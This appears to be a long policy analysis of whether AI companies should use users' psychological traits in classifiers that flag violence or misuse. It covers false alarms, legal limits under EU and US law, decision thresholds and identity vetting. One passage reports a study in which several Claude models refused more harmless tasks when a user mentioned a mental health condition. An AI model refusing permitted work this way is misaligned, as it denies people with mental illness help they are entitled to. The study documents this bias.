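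Some error figures come from school surveillance software. Gaggle, an American company, scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts the school to signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. Associated Press reporters obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, in 2025 and found that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 alerts about homework.

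A third of the alerts were right. A search for future attackers could not do nearly as well, because they are much rarer than distressed or bullied teenagers. The figures don't show how many pupils in trouble the software missed. They also count an alert as correct if the school thought it deserved attention, which is a far easier standard to meet than preventing an attack.

The same reporting shows how a harsh response can make a false alarm more harmful. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her tanned skin made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a school chat. After the software flagged it, police arrested her, and she was strip-searched and spent a night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest and a psychological evaluation. Her mother thought the remark was stupid but plainly not a threat. Tennessee's law on threats against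 schools gave officials little room to treat it as a joke, so the false alarm did harm mainly because of what the law required next.

### Do people hide distress when someone may report them?

Wrongful bans and arrests affect the people a company flags, but monitoring can also change what everyone else is willing to write. After the Florida arrest, the sheriff told the public that "you are never truly anonymous". That warning may deter someone with violent thoughts from attacking, or it may only stop them from mentioning those thoughts.

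Good evidence on chatbot users is scarce, but the US Army provides a close comparison. Soldiers returning from deployment fill in a mental health questionnaire under their own names. For *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment*, Warner and colleagues (2011) also gave soldiers back from Iraq an anonymous survey. On the anonymous survey, soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often, and were more likely to say they wanted help. The named questionnaire therefore missed people who would have accepted treatment.

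In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, nearly six in ten pupils at schools with monitoring software similarly said they held back their true thoughts because of it. This figure is self-reported, and some of what pupils held back may have been cruelty to classmates, which schools would want to deter.

The most worrying evidence comes from laws on what therapists must do about dangerous patients. In 1976 California's highest court ruled in *Tarasoff* that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Other states adopted versions of the rule at different times, and *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared homicide rates before and after. States that required therapists to warn of the danger had about 5 per cent more homicides than they otherwise would have had.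 Edwards suggests this may be because patients stop telling therapists about violent thoughts and therapists avoid patients who have them.

The size of that effect is hard to believe, because very few murderers are in therapy and states change other laws too. It is still a warning for AI companies, because a policy meant to save lives may have led to more deaths. The effect could be smaller for chatbots because they cannot treat anyone, so less is lost if a user stops confiding in them. But it could also be larger, because far more people talk to chatbots than to therapists, and many may do so because no human seems to be listening.

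Silence would also make the classifier less effective. Suppose a company would have caught 16 future attackers from what they wrote, but half of them learn to keep their plans to themselves. It now catches eight. Harmless users who joke, rant or write thrillers have less reason to be careful, so false alarms may fall by much less. Psychological signals would lose the most value, because someone planning an attack can more easily stop mentioning despair than go without answers about explosives.

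### Violence by and against people with mental illness

Serious mental illness is associated with violence, and a company might use that to justify watching people who have it more closely, whatever the figures on lone attackers. *Schizophrenia and Violence* (Fazel, Gulati and colleagues, 2009) pooled 20 studies and found that people with psychosis who did not misuse drugs or alcohol had about twice the general population's odds of violence, while those who did had nearly nine times the general population's odds. People who misused drugs or alcohol but had no psychosis had a similarly raised risk, which suggests that much of the extra danger comes from the drinking and drug use.

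Jeffrey Swanson, a sociologist who studies violence and psychiatric disorder, estimated from American survey data that only about 4 per cent of violence is attributable to serious mental illness. Almost all violence is ordinary assault, often within families, so it is a poor guide to planned attacks on strangers.

People with severe mental illness are much more likely than the general population to be victims of violent crime. Teplin, McClelland and colleagues (2005), in *Crime Victimization in Adults With Severe Mental Illness*, interviewed 936 patients in Chicago. More than a quarter had been the victim of a violent crime in the past year, over 11 times the rate in the general population. A patient who types "he said he'll kill me and I've got a knife now" may well be describing a danger to themselves. A classifier that had already scored the patient as risky could easily count the knife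 as further evidence that the patient is dangerous.

### The cost of a miss

Missing a real attacker can be far worse than any of these false alarms. At Tumbler Ridge, eight people were killed after OpenAI decided not to call the police. In another lawsuit, described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a California woman whose stalker used ChatGPT alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges that a human team reviewed the account the next day, when it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting, and that OpenAI then failed to cut off his access or warn anyone he had named.

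Some referrals may also have prevented serious harm. In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he had noted her hobbies and the places she often went, and that he planned to wait for her in a car park and shoot her and then himself if she rejected him. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

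According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), reporting the plan plausibly prevented harm. That is reasonable, although nobody can know what the man would have done. He told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. His chats included a named victim, a place and a deadline, so a reviewer could see the danger without assessing his personality.

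Defenders of broad screening can accept that most flags are wrong and still argue that a gentle response makes the errors bearable. A simple rule shows when that works. Acting on a flag does more good than harm if

P × q × M > (1 − P) × h

where P is the share of flags that are right, q is the chance that the response stops the attack, M is the harm of an attack and h is the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a slightly vaguer answer about explosives costs a harmless user 1 unit of harm, a police visit costs 10,000, and an attack costs 10 million. These weights are invented, and so are the chances in the table.

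| Response | Harm of a false alarm | Chance of stopping the attack | False alarms worth accepting per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer answer | 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| Police visit | 10,000 | 50% | 500 |

The imaginary test with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity gave about 50,000 false alarms for each attacker. With these weights, that is few enough to justify a vaguer answer but far too many to justify a visit. Flagging everyone with a diagnosis gave about 3.6 million, which would be too many even for a vaguer answer unless the harm of an attack were 36 times larger.

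The argument from mild responses is sound, but it supports good tests more than bad ones. It also overlooks a harm to users as a group. If people with depression learn that a chatbot is more restrictive with them, some will stop mentioning their depression, including those who most need a reply that takes it into account. The company could avoid this problem by giving everyone who asks about explosives the same careful answer.

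### Europe's ban on predicting crime from personality

European Union law may prohibit a company from making this calculation. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans the sale or use of AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits (wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

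The European Commission's *Recital 42*, part of the law's explanatory introduction, gives the reasoning behind the ban. It links the ban to the presumption of innocence, under which people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". It lists nationality, debt and type of car among the characteristics that should not condemn anyone. This reasoning is close to the distinction between conduct signals and trait signals.

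A classifier that inferred narcissism and paranoia from chats and used them to list likely attackers would fit the description of the banned system. The ban covers the prediction itself, so responding mildly to the people listed would be no defence. A classifier that flagged a user for writing "I'm going to shoot up the school" would be much less likely to fall under the ban, because the threat is something the user did and may itself be a crime.

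Systems that combine personality scores with facts about conduct are harder to classify because the ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban is narrow and leaves many kinds of crime prediction lawful. A company might try to escape it by adding one trivial fact about conduct to a personality score. To prevent this, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say the additional facts should be real and substantial.

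The AI Act takes its definition of "profiling" from EU data protection law. The definition, quoted in the annotated text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including predictions about their health, reliability or behaviour. A score based entirely on an account's past conduct could therefore also count as profiling.

An exception to the ban protects most ordinary safety work. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human's assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". For example, a reviewer who has a user's bomb-making questions and a named target could use software to organise the evidence, but could not rely on the exception if they had only a high score for paranoia.

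It is less clear whether the ban covers a private chatbot company. Its text does not limit it to the police. The Commission's guidelines apply it to private companies that act for law enforcement or that must by law assess people for particular crimes, as banks must for money laundering. The guidelines exclude a business that profiles customers to protect its own interests and notices a risk of crime only incidentally.

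A provider that scores users to enforce its own rules could try to rely on that. The defence would be weak for a system built to find future attackers and report them to the police, because its main purpose would be to predict crime. The guidelines are not binding, and the Bundesnetzagentur says each case needs its own assessment, so a provider would face some legal risk either way.

### Health data and automated decisions

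Even if the AI Act did not apply, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, would restrict a psychological classifier. Article 9 bans processing health data unless one of a few exceptions applies. A user's diagnosis is health data. A guess about a diagnosis probably is too, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information counts as sensitive if it indirectly reveals something sensitive. A narcissism score may fall outside Article 9, since it describes a personality and not an illness, but an inferred personality disorder would not.

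The exceptions are of little use to a company looking for attackers. One is explicit consent, which people planning an attack are unlikely to give. Another allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if the person whose data it is cannot give consent. A third covers substantial public interest but requires a basis in EU or national law, so a company cannot decide for itself that its safety programme qualifies. Using data about a user's distress to help that user better raises the same legal question, but consent is more realistic there because the user benefits.

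Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Giving a flagged user a vaguer answer is probably too minor to count, but an automatic ban might, particularly for someone who needs the account for work. If the decision uses health data, the company needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a public-interest basis in law.

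Having a human reviewer make the final decision does not always exempt a company from the rules on automated decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score from SCHUFA, a German agency, was itself an automated decision if the banks deciding on loans relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company whose reviewer approved nearly every ban the software suggested. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions under a contract, but that would not remove the separate protection for health data.

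### When must a company call the police?

The rules discussed so far limit what a company may infer, but others may require it to report what it finds. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises even a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are "likely to take place" as well as those already committed. OpenAI's own test for referring a case is an imminent and credible risk, so the European duty could apply to cases the company would not refer.

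The duty applies to services that store information at a user's request. Saving a chat history resembles that, but writing a reply does not, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. A company under the duty must report a threat it comes across, but this law neither requires nor allows it to build psychological profiles of all its users to find one. Under Recital 56, the law gives hosting services no legal basis for profiling users to find possible crimes, and Article 8 prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

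American federal law mostly permits providers to report users but doesn't require it. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may reveal about users' messages, but allows disclosure to the government if the provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by Constantin, is worded more broadly and covers "serious harm to any person or to property". Providers must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, which helps explain why AI companies make many more reports to NCMEC than they make to the police about violence.

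Canada's federal privacy law also lets a company disclose information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Since Tumbler Ridge, the argument in Canada has been over whether OpenAI was also required to disclose. If British Columbia wins the court order it is seeking, OpenAI could in practice have a duty to disclose before any legislature imposes one on all such companies.

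In South Korea, a company can face legal risk whether or not it reports a user. According to 정, no statute there requires a private platform to report an ordinary violent plot. If the platform doesn't report it, victims may accuse the platform of negligence. If it hands over a conversation, the user may argue that the danger was not urgent enough to qualify for the privacy law's exception.

정 also points out that a company that searches for dangerous conversations may take on more responsibility than one that never looks, because a court may decide that it controlled the risk. This gives companies a reason not to look, and a psychological classifier would strengthen it. If a company had scored a user as high-risk for paranoia and the user later killed somebody, the victim's lawyers would ask why nobody had acted on the score, even if the classifier had been wrong about millions of other people.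 정 advises companies to decide in advance who judges a threat and how they weigh its specificity, target and timing, and to keep a record that nobody can alter afterwards.

### Disability discrimination in the United States

No American federal law matches the European ban on predicting crime from personality. The closest is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which bars businesses open to the public from discriminating against people because of a disability. Serious mental illnesses usually count as disabilities. The law also protects people whom a business wrongly regards as disabled, so a user whom software wrongly labels paranoid could have a claim, as could one with a diagnosis.

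It is unclear whether the ADA covers chatbots. The law was written with shops, hotels and similar places in mind, and American courts disagree about whether it applies to businesses that exist only online. The federal appeals court for California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has generally required a connection to a physical place. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act also forbids disability discrimination and applies to online businesses, so a user there might have a better claim under state law.

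Even if the ADA applied, a company could refuse to serve a user who poses a "direct threat" to others. Federal regulations require the company to assess the individual, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence, and to consider how likely the harm is, how serious it would be and whether a milder measure would reduce it. Safety rules must be based on actual risks, not stereotypes about people with disabilities. A company could probably defend banning the San Francisco man for saying he had bought a rifle and chosen a target. If it banned a user with schizophrenia because people with that diagnosis are, on average, more likely to attack somebody, it would be relying on a generalisation without evidence about that user.

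## When, if ever, should psychological signals feed a risk classifier?

A psychological signal should feed a risk classifier only if it leads to better decisions than the company could make from conduct alone. No trait in the published research has met that standard for AI misuse. Research on lone attackers suggests that few would, but some of its conclusions don't apply to chatbot users because AI misuse differs from terrorism in several ways.

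### Does the lesson from lone attackers carry over?

The lesson applies best to the most serious kinds of misuse, because these are also rare. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. If there were 500 of them among 800 million weekly users, that would be 1 in 1.6 million, and some may only have been curious.

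Misusers also have little in common. Reuters reported that the accounts OpenAI banned in February 2026 included those of romance scammers and of people behind a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. It is hard to think of a personality trait that would identify both groups. The traits psychologists have measured are only weakly linked to cheating and deepfakes, much as mental-health diagnoses are only weakly linked to lone attacks.

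But some misuse is common, as OpenAI's child safety reports show, so the objection about rarity doesn't apply to it. Training data is also less scarce, since a company that has banned thousands of fraudsters has far more examples than the 125 lone actors in Clemmow's study. However, a trait that is only weakly linked to misuse is still a weak predictor when the misuse is common.

A company could use its records to test whether some trait strongly predicts fraud, but those records cover only the fraudsters it caught. If its software mostly catches people who repeat the same clumsy request, fraudsters will look impulsive in its records because the patient ones are missing.

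Chatbot providers can also see conduct directly, because they have a dated record of every request and refusal. Researchers had to reconstruct lone attackers' lives from newspapers and court papers. A guess about someone's personality adds less when there is a good record of what they did, which weakens the case for using traits.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) points to a similar conclusion about a different problem, people's use of AI becoming a problem for themselves. Apart from age, many individual characteristics explained very little about who developed the problem. What people wanted from the AI, and whether they came to use it for emotional purposes, mattered more than how often they used it. The study suggests that screening people at sign-up may therefore measure the wrong things. It doesn't cover harm to others, but a company that scored personality at registration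 could likewise miss a user who turns to fraud a year later.

The most important difference is that a chatbot company can respond mildly. How strong a signal needs to be depends on the action it would justify, so evidence far too weak for an arrest may be good enough for leaving a detail out of an answer.

### How sure must a company be before it acts?

Doctors face a similar decision when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease and the treatment has side effects. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, a method for calculating the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

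The rule given earlier for weighing false alarms against attacks leads to the same kind of threshold. P is now the probability that a given user is dangerous. B, the benefit of acting when the user really is dangerous, is the chance of stopping an attack multiplied by the harm of the attack. C is the cost of acting when the user is harmless. Acting does more good than harm if

P × B > (1 − P) × C

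Adding P × C to both sides gives P × (B + C) > C, so the company should act if

P > C / (B + C)

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the same threshold in the form 1 / (1 + B/C), where B and C each measure the difference between acting and doing nothing.

C should cover more than money. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* also counts medical, psychosocial and opportunity costs. For a wrongful police referral, these would include the user's fear, the officers' lost time, and part of the harm done when other users learn to hide their distress.

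The table uses the invented weights from the earlier example, including 10 million units for an attack. That example assumed that police would stop half of the attacks they heard about. This may be too optimistic, since one of the Southport attacker's schools referred him three times and he still carried out the attack, so the table also includes a more pessimistic version.

| Response | Chance of stopping the attack | B | C | Threshold for acting |
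|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer answer | 1% | 100,000 | 1 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Police referral | 50% | 5,000,000 | 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Police referral | 5% | 500,000 | 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |

The company needs to be about 200 to 2,000 times as sure to call the police as to give a vaguer answer. It should also be more reluctant to call if the police are unlikely to prevent anything.

Nobody knows the right weights, but a company can infer the ones it already uses from its own practice. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. The odds at 20 per cent are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

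By the same reasoning, a company that refers users only when it thinks they have at least a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a wrongful referral. Bereaved families might think nine is far too low. But if OpenAI published such a figure, outsiders would understand much better what it means by an "imminent and credible" risk.

### What does a trait add once conduct is known?

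Suppose a company's software screens users for threats and requests for attack planning, and flags 20,000 people, 100 of whom are dangerous. The company can't refer all 20,000, so it looks for another signal.

A classifier could use a psychological trait or a conduct signal, such as returning after a ban with more practical questions. If 42 per cent of dangerous users and 30 per cent of harmless ones have the trait, its likelihood ratio is 1.4. If 40 per cent of dangerous users and 2 per cent of harmless ones return after a ban in this way, the ratio is 20. These percentages are invented, although 1.4 is about the ratio for a psychiatric diagnosis among lone attackers.

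The odds in the pool are 1 to 199. By Bayes' rule, the trait raises them to 1.4 to 199, or about 1 in 143 as a probability. The conduct signal raises them to 20 to 199, or about 1 in 11. If the two signals are independent, the pool divides into four groups with these risks:

| | Has the trait | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the conduct signal | 1 in 8 | 1 in 13 |
| Does not show it | 1 in 233 | 1 in 393 |

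With a threshold of about 1 in 50 for a police referral, the company should refer everyone in the top row and nobody in the bottom row. The trait changes some of the probabilities quite a lot, but it doesn't change any referral decision. It would do so only if the threshold fell between 1 in 8 and 1 in 13, or between 1 in 233 and 1 in 393. The trait makes no difference to the milder response either, because all four groups are far above the threshold for a vaguer answer.

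Vickers and colleagues use net benefit to compare policies like these. It is the number of correct referrals minus the number of wrongful referrals multiplied by the odds at the threshold. Here those odds are 1 to 50, so 50 wrongful referrals cancel out one correct referral. The published formula also divides by the number of people, which doesn't change the ranking.

| Whom the company refers | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Net benefit |
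|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone in the pool | 100 | 19,900 | −298 |
| Users with the trait | 42 | 5,970 | −77 |
| Users with the conduct signal | 40 | 398 | 32 |

The trait catches two more dangerous users than the conduct signal, but referring people for having the trait is worse than referring nobody. Requiring both signals would not help, because the company would miss more than half of the dangerous users whom the conduct signal finds.

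This example is a favorable case for the trait as a predictor, because it assumes that the company knows who has the trait instead of guessing from text, and that the trait is no more common among harmless people who type threats than among the public.

The example may also be unfair to traits because it treats the two signals as independent. A symptom and a threat can together indicate much more risk than either would alone, as with the man who had delusions about the neighbour he threatened. A person would notice that connection more easily by reading the case than by multiplying two ratios.

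### Should a company ever use traits?

The simplest policy is to keep traits out of risk scoring. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which is about harm that builds up over long use, comes close to this policy. It recommends protecting users "without constructing a comprehensive psychological profile" where possible, and warns that a safety mechanism can create a new risk if it collects more unrelated information. Akpinar and colleagues monitor the chatbot's replies, which also avoids judging users' hidden states.

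Apart from the weak evidence that traits predict misuse, the main reason for this policy is that it's easy to explain. A company can tell depressed users that nothing they write about their depression will count against them. The policy also prevents a score created for a low-stakes purpose from later being used in police referrals.

The usual objection to removing traits from a classifier is that their proxies remain, meaning other features of the text that correlate with those traits. In a study of ChatGPT histories, Sehgal and colleagues found that people with depressive symptoms wrote more at night and used "I" more often. If a classifier learned that long late-night chats often precede a ban, it would send people with depressive symptoms to review more often, even without data on anyone's diagnosis.

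Language models can also react to a diagnosis when nobody has asked them to assess risk. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave several models 176 harmless tasks and harmful versions of them. Some prompts began with a few lines about the user's job and hobbies. Others had the same lines plus one sentence, "I have a mental health condition." Three Claude models refused the harmless tasks at these rates:

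| Model | No description | Job and hobbies | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

For Opus, the extra sentence led to about 14 more refusals. Most models also refused more of the harmful tasks, so the sentence made them more cautious in general. The effects were modest, and some were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Anthropic has since released newer models. Yildirim doesn't claim that stigma caused the change, but in a smaller test on three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect.

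Banning trait features isn't enough, because other features can act as proxies for them. The company also has to check how its system treats people with mental illness. The existence of proxies doesn't justify adding traits deliberately, which would give the system another way to misjudge these people.

A less strict policy is to use psychological signals only to offer support. OpenAI already uses signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts this way, to improve ChatGPT's replies. The argument for this policy is that the company only has to detect distress, not predict violence. Even the weak depression model in Sehgal's study would be accurate enough for deciding when to suggest a helpline.

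*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar separation for serious cases. Risks of self-harm would go to crisis support or emergency services, and only risks to others would be referred to police. One of its reasons is that people who fear coercive treatment may hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians.

The separation is hard to maintain inside a company. OpenAI's safety summaries cover both suicide and violence, and OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. A note that a user was recently suicidal justifies care when they ask about medicines, but not suspicion of hacking when they ask for help with a network scanner.

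Another policy lets trained reviewers consider psychological information once a user's conduct has raised a flag. OpenAI's review process comes closest to this in practice. If a man writes that voices are telling him to stab his flatmate, his symptoms are part of the threat. A reviewer who ignored them might send armed police when a mental health crisis team would better protect him and his flatmate.

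A diagnosis could bias how the reviewer reads everything else. It could make an angry joke look sinister, or lead the reviewer to explain away a real threat, as happened in Southport. Reviewers also need enough time to weigh such information, but OpenAI's review team cannot keep up with its work, according to the Pulitzer Center.

The eight criteria that Cheon and colleagues propose for police referrals would limit this danger. They are based partly on the rules for when therapists may break confidentiality. A referral must concern serious harm to life or physical safety. A person must review it, and the decision must rest on facts in the conversation. The harm should normally be imminent and the target identifiable, with a narrow exception for users who have clearly intended and prepared an attack but haven't revealed when or against whom.

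The company would also have to publish in advance which kinds of fact decide a referral. Cheon and colleagues give target, means, timing and preparation as examples, and a reviewer can look for each of these in what the user wrote. A company that also relied on signs of psychosis would have to disclose that, and users with psychosis might then stop mentioning their symptoms.

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues compared 27 public documents from six American AI companies with these criteria. Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, and whether that limit applied depended on which of its documents took priority. None of the six disclosed which specific facts decide a referral, so outsiders can't tell how much weight any company's reviewers give to a user's mental health.

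The most permissive policy is to use any feature that makes the classifier more accurate. Taipale comes closest to this policy, defending data mining on the grounds that any appreciable improvement over chance helps busy staff. Supporters of the policy can point out that psychological information may clear people as well as incriminate them. A reviewer who recognises obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, will be less alarmed by someone who keeps asking whether they might hurt a loved one. If the company bans such information, it may wrongly flag more of the people it wanted to protect.

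That is a good reason to tell reviewers about the disorder, but a weaker reason to include it in an automatic score. A model trained on a few hundred cases is more likely to treat obsessive questions about violence as dangerous than to recognise this exception. Accuracy can also improve slightly on average while the model makes many more errors about one group. The policy therefore depends on whether the improvement is real and who the errors affect, and a company can test both.

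### Four tests for a trait signal

The first test is whether the signal predicts future misuse. A company could build its model on accounts up to the end of June, stop changing it, score every account in July, and wait until December to see who misused the service.

Testing the model on the data used to build it would prove very little. Vickers and colleagues describe a model with 20 variables and 500 patients, a tenth of whom have the disease. Even if all 20 variables are random numbers, their model will typically have an area under the curve of about 0.70 on those patients, although its true value is 0.50. The best depression model in Sehgal's study had an area under the curve of only 0.59.

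The problem is worse when there are few cases. Vickers and colleagues sampled data on 740 men who had prostate biopsies. At a threshold of 60 per cent, a model built on 100 cancers looked about 4 per cent more useful than it did in the full data, while one built on 20 looked about 19 per cent more useful. Statistical corrections can remove much of this overestimate, but they can't show whether a model will still work after fraudsters change their methods or the company releases a new chatbot.

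The company also needs to look for misuse as carefully among users with low scores as among those with high ones. If reviewers read only the accounts that score high for paranoia, nearly all the misuse they find will be in those accounts, and the score will seem to predict misuse even if it doesn't. Reviewing a random sample of the other accounts would reveal this mistake.

The second test is whether the trait adds anything to conduct signals. The company should build one model with the trait and one without, then compare their net benefit at the threshold for the action it plans to take. The trait in the earlier example would fail, because it changed no decisions at the threshold for a police referral or for a vaguer answer. Passing the test for vaguer answers wouldn't justify using a trait for bans, because the trait might fail at the threshold for a ban.

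The company should then compare error rates for users with and without a mental disorder. An overall false alarm rate of 1 per cent could combine a rate of 1.7 per cent among the 30 per cent of users who have a disorder with 0.7 per cent among the rest. A harmless user with a disorder would then be more than twice as likely to face a false alarm.

Measuring this is hard because the company usually doesn't know who is ill, and the law restricts its use of health data. It could ask volunteers to complete an interview or questionnaire and consent to the comparison. It could also copy Yildirim's method and run the same conversation through the classifier with and without a sentence about mental health. If the sentence raises the risk score of a request for help with a spreadsheet, the classifier is using a trait, even if its designers didn't intend it to. For severe conditions, the company would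 need a very large sample. OpenAI warns that conversations with signs of psychosis or mania are so rare that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly.

The last test is whether a wrongly flagged user can correct the mistake. Age prediction is only a partial model, because an adult wrongly flagged as a minor can prove their age, but a user wrongly flagged as paranoid has no similar proof. TechRadar notes that even those adults object to handing over more personal details to correct the system's mistake.

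An appeal should therefore be about the user's conduct. The company could show the user which messages led to the decision, and a second reviewer could judge them without seeing any psychological score. If the decision can't be justified without the score, the company should reverse it. An appeal works for bans but comes too late for a police referral. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling users about a referral once the danger has passed, but none of the six companies has said whether it does this.

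Fraud is common enough for a company to run all these tests. Lone attacks are too rare for that, so a signal that uses traits to predict them is unlikely to pass even the first test.

### Checking who may use a dangerous tool

A company can limit some of the most dangerous misuse without judging anyone's psychology, by giving its most powerful tools only to people whose identity and work it has checked. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI chose this approach for cybersecurity. Someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to fix the code or attack it. Because the request is worded the same either way, a classifier that screens messages will either hinder honest researchers or help some criminals.

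Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that by April 2026 OpenAI was relying less on restricting what its models could do and more on checking who used them. The company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

Individual applicants show a government identity document and go through a bank-style identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 2026 they have also needed a passkey tied to a physical device, which makes a stolen account harder to use. Members who don't comply go back to the ordinary version of ChatGPT until they complete the missing step, a much milder consequence than a ban.

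Biology programmes look more at the institution. OpenAI considers an organisation's biosafety and security controls before giving researchers a less restricted service, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says a tool for studying how easily a virus spreads can help with vaccine design but could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. It supports managed access partly because a provider that knows its users' identities can oversee what they do.

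Identity and profession are facts about a person, but verifying them is fairer than inferring a trait because the applicant knows what the company is checking and can document both. A qualified researcher with schizophrenia meets the same conditions as any other researcher.

Vetting also reduces the number of people who could misuse the tool. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 million users would attack somebody in a year. If 100,000 people had vetted access and attackers were no more likely than anyone else to be among them, the expected number of attackers with access would be 0.02. Attackers might try harder to get in, but even if they were 50 times as likely as other users to have access, the expected number would be only one.

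The checks can't reveal what someone intends to do. A criminal with a real job in computer security could pass them, and a trusted employee could turn against an employer. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for a related cybersecurity programme, that the checks won't prevent all misuse. It therefore keeps its other safeguards in place for vetted users, so their conduct still matters after admission.

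Vetting also causes problems for harmless people. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers may find it hard to prove a professional need, and some people have no suitable identity document. Someone who fails the check may turn to another provider or to an open-weight model, which people can download and run without anyone's permission.

Vetted access does little to prevent ordinary violence, because the information involved, such as how to take the safety off a shotgun, is too common to restrict to people with a professional licence. A company still has to judge users who ask for it by what they write.
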